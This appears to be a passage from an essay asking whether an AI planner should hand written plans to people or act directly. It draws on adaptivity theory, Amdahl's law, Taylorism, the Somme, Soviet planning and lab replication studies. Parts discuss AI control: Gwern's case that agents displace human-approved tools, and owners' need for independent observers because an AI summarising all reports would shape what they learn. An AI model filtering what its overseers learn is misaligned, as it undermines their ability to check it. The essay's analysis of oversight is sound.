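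These guarantees no longer hold when an extra pick can do harm, and Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap then has no limit. For the same kind of goal, Gupta and colleagues prove a limit of 40 if people can discard the harmful picks after seeing the results. A firm therefore loses less from a fixed plan when it can cancel its trial orders. They also give an example of a goal without diminishing returns for which the gap grows exponentially with the number of items. The doors have a similar structure, because the note and the right door are worth something only together. Feedback matters most when the parts of a plan have to match, like a bracket, a battery and a handlebar, and least when they can replace one another, like favourable reviews of a lamp.

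A chain can have some feedback without having it after every step. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) studies how to reach a target of size Q with as few resources as possible in *r* rounds, when results arrive only between rounds. Ignoring smaller factors, this takes Q^(1/r) times the resources of a fully adaptive plan in the worst case. If Q is a million, one round can take a million times as much, two rounds a thousand times, three rounds a hundred times and six rounds ten times. An artifact chain naturally works in such rounds, with a batch of documents followed by a batch of results. None of these proofs depends on whether the planner or somebody else carries out the steps.

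How much a round helps depends on what its results reveal. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The written instruction "turn each dial until it clicks" works only if whoever carries it out can hear the click.

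### Errors that build up over handoffs

A project with 20 necessary steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. For the project to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Checking helps a great deal. Suppose checks catch 80% of failures and allow one retry, which again succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the project's 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%.

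Both results assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Real failures often share a cause. In the extreme case, either a single misunderstanding in the first document ruins all 20 steps or every step succeeds, and the project succeeds 95% of the time even without checks. But shared causes also make checks less useful. A reviewer who misread a standard the same way the planner did won't notice the error, and a second attempt from the same faulty drawing will probably fail too. If retries work only half the time, the 79% chance of success drops to 54%.

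A planner who acts directly would also have to get through 20 steps. The calculation counts against an artifact chain only if handing over a document makes steps fail more often. If direct action raised each step's success rate from 95% to 97%, the project would succeed 54% of the time rather than 36%. A handoff may instead reduce errors, since someone has to read the document before acting on it.

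The time a project takes also depends on how much work each failure destroys. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, so an interruption destroys only the group he is working on. With a 1% chance of a call as each part goes in, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, since Simon's shortcut leaves out much of the time Hora spends on groups he completes without interruption.) A finished drawing or test report can serve as a stable group, an advantage that critics of working through documents tend to overlook. In the 20-step project, a team that notices every failure at once but has to start again from the beginning needs about 36 steps on average. If it only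 has to repeat the failed step, it needs about 21.

### Which goals come apart

Hora's method requires a watch that can be divided into groups of parts. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts affect each other only weakly compared with what goes on inside each part. His example is a building with solid walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is about even throughout the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures. Ando and Simon (1961) supplied the mathematics for this in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*.

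A document passed between teams works much like that thermometer. The people designing the lamp's electronics can work from a page giving the battery's size, weight and price, as long as nothing else about the battery affects their work. Simon thought most systems in nature, and organisations too, are close enough to this pattern. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, found this a little optimistic, because the remaining connections are nonlinear and their effects hard to predict. For instance, a slightly heavier battery may make no difference until the lamp starts to slip on cobblestones.

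Handoffs can also waste what people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it all to a planner. Suppose a firm has ten possible brackets. The designer knows which would hold on a rough road, and the toolmaker knows which the factory can mould. Each bracket has a 30% chance of passing each test, independently. At least one bracket passes both tests 61% of the time. But if the designer picks one that holds and sends only that drawing, the factory can use it 29% of the time. If the designer sends every drawing that holds, about three on average, the toolmaker can choose among them and the firm gets the full 61%. This works for ten brackets, but a launch plan has too many acceptable versions to list.

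*Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987) summarises the sociologist James Thompson's 1967 distinction between three ways in which work units depend on each other. In *pooled* dependence, each unit contributes separately to the whole, and no work passes between them. In *sequential* dependence, one unit's output is the next one's input. In *reciprocal* dependence, work goes back and forth, so each unit has to adjust to what the other does. Thompson thought standard rules suited the pooled kind, plans the sequential kind and mutual adjustment the reciprocal kind.

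A goal such as putting the same display in 200 shops is mostly pooled, so one good instruction sheet will serve all of them. Making a lamp from an approved drawing is mostly sequential, so it suits a chain of documents, though errors build up as just described. Developing a new kind of lamp with a factory that has never made one is reciprocal, because the drawing depends on what the machines can do and the choice of machines depends on the drawing. A chain can still work here, but only if documents go in both directions. The less each side knows about the other, the more rounds it needs.

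Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scale only ranks the three kinds of dependency, so it can't be used to tell, for example, whether three pooled dependencies amount to more than one reciprocal one. They propose measuring how much a unit's results vary with its own choices (R), with another unit's choices regardless of its own (F), and with whether the two sets of choices match (B). The unit's dependence is then (F² + B²) ÷ (R² + F² + B²). If a factory's results vary by 6 points with its own care and 3 with the quality of the drawing, its dependence is 9/45, or 0.2. If they also vary by 6 points with whether the drawing matches the machine settings, its dependence rises to 45/81, or 0.56. A firm could in principle calculate this for each handoff and hold meetings where B is large.

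Projects typically change their mix of coordination methods (standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams) as they proceed, according to *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, a study of how design and manufacturing departments worked together on circuit boards and aircraft tubing. A chain of documents might therefore suit one phase of a project and fail in another.

### Slow steps

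Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose the job takes one unit of time, and a share *f* of that goes on steps that somebody makes *s* times as fast. The job now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so it runs

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

A project of six rounds, each with 2 weeks of design and 10 weeks in which people build and test, lasts 72 weeks, one-sixth of them spent on design. An AI system that designs instantly shortens it to 60 weeks, which is only 1.2 times as fast. If the designs are also good enough to halve the number of rounds, the project takes 30 weeks, or 2.4 times as fast. In this example, improving the designs saves far more time than producing them faster. Even with a week of human review added to each of the three remaining rounds,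 the project is still about 2.2 times as fast. But the system can skip three rounds only if it already knows what they would have revealed, for example from simulations or earlier projects.

A system that acts directly can instead speed up the building and testing. If it designs instantly and uses machines that build and test twice as fast as people do, it finishes all six rounds in 30 weeks. This also makes it 2.4 times as fast, without improving any of the plans.

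### The case for systems that act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, bases an economic argument on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, until a somewhat worse program that acts alone outperforms a better one that waits for approval. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but players later mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

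Gwern also argues that a system that chooses what to try next can learn from far fewer trials than one that has to use the data it is given. Suppose the firm wants to find the temperature at which a bracket cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at evenly spaced temperatures takes about 1,000 brackets. Testing at the middle of the range, then at the middle of whichever half contains the cracking point, and so on, takes ten. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves in recorded human games of Go, and became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best adviser.

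That last argument concerns only the performance of the best possible systems. It assumes that an agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act, whereas people who prefer advisers fear that it will act at the wrong moment. The learning argument is stronger, but it doesn't require giving an AI system control over anything outside a computer. Many of Gwern's examples concern which part of an image to examine or which data to train on, and AlphaGo's self-play was only against itself. For the bracket, people could run the ten tests at the system's request, as Karnofsky suggested. This takes ten handoffs instead of one, which matters little if each test needs a day in the freezer but would be impossible for a trading program that makes thousands of decisions a second.

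The economic argument is likewise convincing for trading, but much less convincing for a drug trial in which patients need a year to respond. Drexler, whose 2019 report Gwern cites as an opposing view, nevertheless expects specialised services to do well economically. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

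### People working under AI direction

The six-round example assumed that people take ten weeks to build and test, no matter who writes the plan. Good instructions might also make people faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that having AI direct human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems advise each of them in real time, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

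The estimate multiplies three factors. Davidson and Hadshar expect workers to become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run organisations contribute a factor of about three, roughly the lead top firms have over average ones. People moving from office jobs into manual work contribute another factor of two. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill still treat AI-directed human labour as the first of three phases, with self-replicating machines next.

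The last factor reflects more workers, so AI direction itself accounts for about a sixfold gain. Even that estimate may count some gains twice, since top firms may be ahead partly because they employ better workers. The estimate also depends on advice closing most of the gap between average and excellent workers. Advice will close less of it if the difference lies in strength or in tacit knowledge, such as the feel of a screw in soft plastic. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for differences in equipment, which advice can't remove quickly, by using a less extreme benchmark for firms than for workers.

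Giving a worker spoken instructions every few seconds also poses a problem for an artifact chain, because it leaves no finished document for anyone to inspect beforehand. The system is then acting through the worker, with feedback as fast as an agent's. Some of the gain from better organisation could still come through documents, such as a new factory layout that managers read before moving any machines. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how much.

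### Numbers that somebody has to measure

To apply these results to a real project, a firm would have to know how often steps fail with and without a handoff, how many failures share a cause, and how many rounds a better plan would save. Firms rarely have these figures. The adaptivity results also assume that the planner knows every option and the probability of every result, but a firm launching a new lamp may not even know that a rival is about to cut its price.

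Rough figures may not be enough either. Suppose the firm watches 100 steps and sees 95 succeed. The true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A project with 20 independent steps would have a 10% chance of success at the lower rate and a 67% chance at the higher one.

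## Planning staffs and operators in factories, armies and planned economies

A firm without such figures can still look at organisations that have taken planning away from the people who did the work. Factories, armies and governments have all tried this on a large scale, with some people making the plans and others carrying them out.

### Taylor's instruction cards

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, thought workmen should not have to work out how to do their own jobs. In *Shop Management* (1903), he argued that complicated work costs less if a planning department does as much of the thinking as possible. The department wrote an instruction card for each job, much as a draughtsman supplies a drawing. Eight specialised foremen replaced the usual one. Four passed on the department's directions, and four helped on the shop floor with setting up, speed, inspection and repairs. Each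 workman wrote down information for the department every day. Senior managers saw mainly the unusually good and bad results.

Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, describes how this worked for labourers who shovelled ore and coal at Bethlehem Steel. Each morning a man took two slips of paper from his pigeonhole. One listed the tools he needed and where to start. The other showed how much he had done and earned the day before, and was yellow if he had missed his target. By Taylor's figures, about 140 men replaced a gang of 400 to 600, and each moved 59 tons a day instead of 16. Daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.88, but the cost of handling a ton fell by more than half, even counting the clerks' wages.

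Taylor's most famous example is the loading of pig iron at the same company. Men carried 92-pound bars, called pigs, up a plank into a railway car, and each loaded about 12.5 tons a day. Taylor decided that a first-class man could load 47.5 tons, or one pig every 31 seconds for ten hours. A labourer he calls Schmidt agreed to try this in return for about 60% more pay. According to Taylor, a man with a watch stood over Schmidt all day and told him when to lift, walk and rest, and Schmidt reached the target.

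Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, went back to the primary sources and concluded that the story was wrong. According to a critical account quoted in the blog post *Lean Manufacturing*, the target came from a fourteen-minute sample, scaled up to a full day with a 40% "adjustment". Taylor told Congress that his adjustments in other experiments ranged from 20% to 225%. The target, though precise, therefore depended heavily on a guess about how much rest people need. The shovelling figures also come from Taylor. They don't show how much the slips achieved, because he raised the men's pay and picked the best workers at the same time as he introduced the slips.

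Taylor's work on cutting metal makes a better case for planners. A machinist at a lathe has to choose a speed and a feed, and Taylor counted twelve things that affect the best choice, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. He and his colleagues experimented for about 26 years and put the results into slide rules that gave an answer in under half a minute. In one shop that had made the same machine for ten years or more, they used the slide rules to cut typical parts between 2.5 and 9 times as fast as before. No machinist could have run that many experiments alongside the day's work, so the planners had knowledge that the machinists lacked.

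Mass producers achieved even more by planning the product and the work together. In 1913 and 1914 the Ford Motor Company cut the labour needed to assemble a car chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about one and a half, using interchangeable parts, a moving line and short, fixed tasks. But Ford made one model in huge numbers, so each improvement to a task saved labour on many thousands of cars. A firm that launches a new lamp every year would gain much less from the same effort.

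### What the cards left out

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers under Taylor's system collected workers' know-how, kept it in the planning office and handed it back one instruction at a time. He called this the separation of conception from execution, and thought its main purpose was control over workers. In his account, it also made each worker cheaper and easier to replace, and over time left workers unable to do the planning themselves. Later sociologists objected that many employers had found it more profitable to give skilled workers some freedom, and that workers kept adapting their instructions whatever the planners intended.

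In a work-to-rule, workers protest by following every written rule exactly, and output drops. The political scientist James Scott describes one at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Workers there went back to the engineers' procedures and stopped using the quicker ones they had worked out over the years, knowing this would slow production and lower quality. The factory's normal output had depended on methods that weren't in the documents.

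It is hard to tell from a work-to-rule how much normal output had depended on workers departing from the written procedures. Workers in a dispute want to slow things down, so they choose the slowest reading of each rule, and some of the rules may exist for safety rather than speed. Someone who wanted the plan to succeed would lose less output by following the procedures exactly. But an AI planner given only the engineers' procedures and the normal output figures would conclude that the procedures worked well.

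One car factory kept detailed instructions and still used its workers' knowledge. General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982 and reopened it two years later as NUMMI, a joint venture run by Toyota, with many of the same workers. The management researcher Paul Adler found that jobs there were specified as closely as Taylor wanted, but each team timed its own tasks, agreed on the best method, wrote it down and changed it when someone found a better one. Quality and productivity soon came close to those of Toyota's plants in Japan. Toyota changed much else, including job security and relations with suppliers, but the case at least shows that detailed instructions need not come from a separate department.

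### Orders that leave the method open

Prussia's general staff was a permanent body of officers trained to plan wars. Under Helmuth von Moltke, its chief from 1857, it planned in detail whatever it could control. When war with France broke out in 1870, the staff used railway timetables to move about 460,000 men to the frontier in eighteen days, by the historian Michael Howard's count. It could schedule the trains this closely because it knew the track well and the trains were not under fire. Moltke did not expect a plan to survive the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he gave much less detailed instructions for what came after it.

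The German drill regulations of 1906, quoted in *Command or Control?* (Bungay, 2015), made it a rule that senior commanders should order no more than they had to, make their intention clear and let subordinates choose the means. A subordinate who knew the purpose could carry on if the situation changed or the commander was killed. Soldiers now call this kind of order a mission order. It is like a very short instruction card, and it works only if the reader has the training to work out the details it leaves out.

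When the British army attacked on the Somme on 1 July 1916, its artillery followed a fixed timetable of "lifts", the moments when the guns moved their fire on to the next line, and the infantry had to keep to it. Units below a corps (a group of several divisions) could not change the timetable on their own. The chief of staff of Fourth Army explained in May that the army had grown quickly and lost many experienced officers, so its troops were used to precise, detailed orders. Commanders from battalion level upwards were told to stay at their headquarters so that information could reach the corps.

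Bungay follows one corps, under Lieutenant General Thomas Morland, hour by hour. It had to take the village of Thiepval and the Schwaben Redoubt, a strongpoint on the high ground. The attack began at 7:30. An hour later, Morland knew that one brigade had succeeded at the redoubt and that his other brigades were in trouble. At 8:32 the successful brigade's division asked whether the next brigade should still advance to the German second line. Morland waited for more information. At 9:16 he decided to hold the brigade back, but it had already set off and the telephone lines were dead. Some of its men reached the second line ahead of schedule and came under shellfire.

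At about 9:30 the commander of the reserve division asked to reinforce the successful brigade and attack the Germans from the side. Morland refused. That afternoon the reserves attacked Thiepval from the front and failed, and by 10:30 at night the Germans had retaken the redoubt. Morland's corps had 9,643 casualties, against about 2,000 in the German division opposite.

A longer plan would not have helped Morland much. Two weeks earlier, a conference had advised sending reserves where the advance was going well and attacking strong places from the flank and rear, which favoured the reserve commander's proposal. But it had also warned against advancing beyond the reach of support, so Morland could have justified either decision. To choose well, he needed to know what was happening on the hill, and the reports from Thiepval were so vague that his headquarters still called the situation there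 "obscure" at 2:30 in the afternoon.

German messages travelled no faster. A German general ordered a counterattack at 10:15 a.m., but one of the battalions did not receive the order until 3:00 p.m., fifteen minutes after it had attacked. Its officers hardly needed the order, because on 27 June the division had told all units to throw the enemy out at once if he got into that sector. A company sent forward only to find out how far the British had got also joined the attack on its own initiative.

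Bungay uses the day to teach managers to state a purpose and leave people free to pursue it, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The Germans were defending ground they had been fortifying for nearly two years, and separate units could easily act on a purpose like "get the redoubt back". The British infantry had to advance just behind their own shells, without portable radios, and men who used their initiative to arrive early could be killed by their own side's guns. In Thompson's terms, the infantry and artillery depended on each other reciprocally but could coordinate only through a schedule. Rigid timetables also sometimes worked. On the same day, the right wing of Fourth Army captured Montauban and Mametz and, as Simkins reports, advanced about a mile. At Messines a year later, a very elaborate timetable helped the British take the ridge in a day.

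British planners did not dictate everything either. Brigadier-General James Jardine had watched Japanese infantry creep close to the Russian lines before rushing them in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and he wanted his men to follow 30 to 40 yards behind the barrage. His superiors were sceptical but let him do it. His troops took the Leipzig Redoubt, their division's only real success that day. But Fourth Army had not passed his method on to all its other brigades.

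German units were better at sharing what they learned. Defence-in-Depth's *Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (2015) describes how they wrote "lessons reports" during the battle and passed them quickly to each other, without waiting for a central planner to revise anything. They used these reports to build a new defensive doctrine, which the high command approved only after the battle.

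### Sending someone to look

In *Command in War* (1985), Martin van Creveld draws on campaigns since antiquity to identify three ways an army can respond when it has too little information for its task. It can try to process more information, simplify itself so that it needs less, or divide the task into parts and give each to a unit able to handle it semi-independently. He argues that dividing the task has been best in virtually every case, whatever the technology. The timetable of 1916 reduced the need for information, since nobody had to ask where the infantry was if it kept to the plan.

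Van Creveld also thinks that after a task is divided, reports must still flow regularly in both directions, people need informal ways to talk to each other, and headquarters must look for information it hasn't been sent. He calls the officer who looks for this information a "directed telescope".

*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) gives the history of such officers. Napoleon sent one aide to visit an army corps and report on its infantry, guns and hospitals, and on any rumours. Moltke assigned trusted officers to units at the front, and their private letters supplemented the official reports. In the First World War, German staff officers visited their own section of the line every week with a questionnaire about morale, supplies and fortifications. The commanders there gradually accepted them and spoke more frankly. Griffin thinks the British commander, Douglas Haig, kept to his plan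 on the Somme partly because he had no such officers. It took days for anyone to realise how large the defeat was.

Observers can also do damage. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, lost the goodwill of some of his generals because his liaison officers' unfavorable reports led to dismissals, and a commander who fears for his job has good reason to hide problems from a visitor. In Vietnam, American commanders watched from helicopters. Van Creveld describes a company commander in a firefight while his battalion, brigade and division commanders circled at increasing heights above him, all asking him by radio to explain what was going on. Abel also complains in *Controlling C3* (1990) that good communications let a distant superior overrule the officer on the spot.

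More data did not solve the problem in Vietnam. Headquarters counted enemy dead, attacks and "pacified" villages because there was no front line to track on a map. Troops under pressure for more figures learned to report whatever looked good. Even an accurate figure could have opposite meanings. Fewer clashes could mean that the enemy was losing or that nobody could find him.

### Targets for a whole economy

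The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, tried to coordinate most of an economy with documents. For each important product it drew up a *material balance*, a table listing the product's sources (production, imports and stocks) on one side and its uses on the other. If the uses exceeded the sources, planners raised the production target or cut somebody's supply.

Each correction upset other balances. Suppose an extra ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and an extra ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel for pit props and machinery. To supply 100 more tons of steel to builders, the mines have to dig 50 more tons of coal, which takes 5 more tons of steel, which takes 2.5 more tons of coal, and so on. In total, the steelworks must make 100 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 105.3, more tons. The calculation settles in a few rounds for two products, but planners working by hand on hundreds of products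 had time for only a few of the corrections. They often avoided the rest by cutting supplies to unimportant users or assuming that factories would manage with less material.

Gosplan and the ministries sent down a yearly plan with production targets and supply allocations. Factories sent up statistics and requests for materials. The main cycle took a year, and a factory might not get its final targets until well into January. The process was slow, but it let the government concentrate resources on a few products that were easy to count. Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tons in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. As part of the same programme, the government took grain from the countryside by force, and millions of people starved.

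Targets caused trouble wherever quality or variety mattered. A ton of nails can be 10,000 large ones or 500,000 small ones, so a factory with a target in tons has an incentive to make large ones. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a factory that had met its plan with a single gigantic nail. The economist Alec Nove described actual cases of steel sheet made too thick and heavy because the plan measured it in tons.

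Managers also controlled what the planners knew. Joseph Berliner, an American economist, interviewed Soviet managers who had emigrated and published the results in 1957. The managers had hidden part of their capacity and asked for more materials than they needed. If a factory with a target of 100 produced 110, it got a bonus once and a target of about 110 from then on, so it made sense for a manager to stop at 102. When planned supplies failed to arrive, factories sent unofficial agents to find them through favours and barter, so the economy, like Caterpillar, relied on people doing things that weren't in the plan.

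Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) had explained why a central planner would struggle even with honest managers. The relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a certain ship sailing half empty. Statistics leave this knowledge out because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what someone ought to do. Hayek concluded that people who know the circumstances should make the decisions. They also need to know what is happening elsewhere, but he thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

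The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second. That would have solved the problem of the steel and the coal, but Gosplan still wouldn't have known about the half-empty ship or the spare capacity that managers hid.

Hayek's argument is about running an economy, so it is a weaker objection to planning within a single firm. Firms plan internally, but they can use market prices to do it. If the lamp firm's planner asks for a rare alloy, the supplier's quote will reflect its scarcity. Gosplan had no comparable signal, which is one reason its failures are weaker evidence about the lamp firm than they seem.

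Large companies have nevertheless had similar problems. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg attacked the planning departments that many of them had set up since the 1960s. He thought these departments wrongly assumed that they could predict the future, understand a business from reports without being involved in it, and come up with a strategy by following a formal procedure. The figures they received were late and left out most of the detail. The lamp firm's January figures, for example, might show that returns have doubled but not that the bracket snaps when a rider pulls at it with gloves on. Mintzberg still thought planners were useful for analysing options and for turning a strategy that managers had already found into budgets and schedules.

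### Stories with a moral

These cases are few, and so much changed at once in each that they can't isolate the effect of the kind of order used. Mission orders are not enough to win a war, since Germany used them and lost both world wars. Brian Hall, who has studied the British army's communications, finds that the army had a flexible communications system only by 1918, so some of what looks like rigid thinking in 1916 may have been due to a shortage of working telephones and radios.

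Writers also tend to choose cases for the lesson they want to teach. Perdue, in *'Lions Led by Donkeys'*, reads the first day of the Somme as a failure to follow today's American doctrine of mission command. But the Western Front Association's *The True Texture of the Somme* points out that the British army, which suffered 57,000 casualties that day, never had another day like it in that war. Mintzberg illustrated the faults of corporate planners with the British offensive at Passchendaele in 1917, citing the claim that no senior operations officer from headquarters visited the battlefield in four months. Griffin tells a story, which some historians doubt, that a chief of staff asked after that battle why nobody had told him about the conditions. Management textbooks have used the story of Schmidt and his pig iron in a similar way. Such stories show how a handoff can go wrong, but nobody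 can use them to estimate how often it does.

### What an AI planner would change

An AI system could prevent the failures caused by slow reading and arithmetic. It could follow the effects of a steel target through every balance, read all the workmen's daily notes instead of only the exceptions, and rewrite every instruction card overnight. It could also do for thousands of small jobs what Taylor's team took 26 years to do for metal cutting, provided somebody runs the experiments or good simulations exist.

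Faster planning would have done little for Morland, because messages weren't getting through. It would also have done little to stop managers hiding capacity from Gosplan, unless the planner also changed what they gained by hiding it. *Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster, 2003) criticised American defence planners for assuming that information technology would remove nearly all uncertainty from war. An opponent can react to a plan and conceal information from the planners. The lamp firm's competitors would do the same, and they may have AI planners too.

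It is harder to predict how well an AI system could gather know-how that nobody has written down. It has far more time than a staff officer to ask people questions, and it could watch an assembler through a camera. But answering questions takes up workers' time. If each of 200 shop workers spends five minutes an hour answering, that uses the labour of nearly 17 of them. Some knowledge also appears only when a problem does, as when an assembler notices that today's plastic feels softer than usual. A planner can't collect that in advance, but it can leave the assembler free to act on it.

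Instruction cards and mission orders also differ in who chooses the method. With a Taylor card, the planner chooses every step, and the worker may not know what the steps are for. If an AI system instead writes only "get returns below 2% without making it harder to return a lamp", the staff choose the means, and the owners can check the whole order in a few seconds. The firm would lose some performance wherever the system has a better method, as Taylor had for the lathe. In those cases the firm could use exact settings from the system once it has tested them, and it could ask for a statement of purpose wherever staff will have information the system lacks. Stating only the purpose works while staff are skilled enough to choose good methods, and if Braverman was right, years of following cards would reduce that skill.

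The owners would also need their own directed telescope. If the AI system writes the plans and also summarises all the reports, the owners will learn only what the system passes on about the factory. They could send someone to spend a day there every month, talk to the assemblers and report directly to them. Joffre's experience suggests they shouldn't use those reports to decide whom to fire.

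## Studies of written procedures passed from one group to another

Laboratories provide better evidence than armies and factories, which seldom record how often a handoff failed or why. A scientist who follows somebody else's written method usually finds out whether it worked. Sociologists and biologists have studied many such attempts, and in some cases identified what the document had left out.

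### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. At speed *v* and an angle of lean θ, the curve needs a radius of about

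v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of five degrees at 18 kilometres an hour, that is about 29 metres, and at half the speed about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule. It wouldn't help a beginner either, since nobody can work out a radius while falling, and the rule leaves out much else that a rider has to deal with. An instruction can therefore be correct and still not enable its reader to do the task.

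### The laser that nobody built from paper

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed a new gas laser, the TEA laser, as it spread from one laboratory to another. The TEA laser works at ordinary air pressure, at which an electric discharge through a gas usually collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the discharge across the laser, from side to side, in very short pulses. It had a laser running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment was not especially expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

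In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but none had got one to work that way. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. Scientists also told Collins about two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

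Visits often failed too, because the people who had built the laser did not know which of its features mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One British laboratory found such exact electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly, so the electrodes had not needed such precision. Collins thought that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

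However, these documents were a poor test of what writing can do, because many of the people who wrote them weren't trying to teach anyone. They wrote the early articles mainly to show that they had been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it. University laboratories feared that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas, so some answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else.

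A later article was much more helpful and included scale drawings, photographs and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask if the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether this laser would work.

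### Repeating cancer experiments

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat experiments from influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that they chose 193 experiments from 53 papers and tried to write a full protocol for each. They could not write any of the protocols from the paper alone. For 17 experiments, they needed only a few clarifications, such as a catalogue number or how crowded the cells should be at a certain step. For 10, they needed extreme clarifications. In one of these 10, the paper did not give the number of cells to inject into each mouse or the exact days to take measurements.

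The researchers then asked the original authors for help. They rated the authors extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments. For another 32%, the authors gave no help or did not reply. Even one author they rated moderately helpful answered a request for details by writing that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who faced more questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20), so the work of answering explains little of the difference in helpfulness.

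Other experts then reviewed the protocols, and the journal always invited at least one original author to take part. The project ended up with instructions for 87 experiments that were much fuller than those in the papers. Its laboratories started 76 of these experiments and could carry out only 25 as written. In one experiment, tumours in mice were supposed to glow before the mice received a drug. The tumours grew, but the laboratory detected no light, so it had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find a new timetable. In another, too few cells took up a gene the experiment needed. The laboratory tried new cells and followed the original authors' suggestions, then gave up as costs rose. Of the 51 experiments that needed changes, the laboratories made all the changes in 21 and none in 12.

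The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments, at about $53,000 each. On average, it took 197 weeks to get from choosing a paper to an accepted report, including 90 weeks of laboratory work. Some of the other 143 experiments were not completed for reasons other than bad instructions. The project dropped some viable experiments to save money for others that were further along. Some authors would not share materials. One group agreed to share a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but it had not arrived after more than a year of legal paperwork, so the project made its own.

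Even with a perfect protocol, a laboratory may also fail to repeat a result because the result was wrong or exaggerated. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared the completed replications with the original experiments. Among positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. Someone who gets a poor result from an AI system's plan may likewise be unable to tell whether the plan was unclear or was clear but mistaken.

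### One protocol in several laboratories

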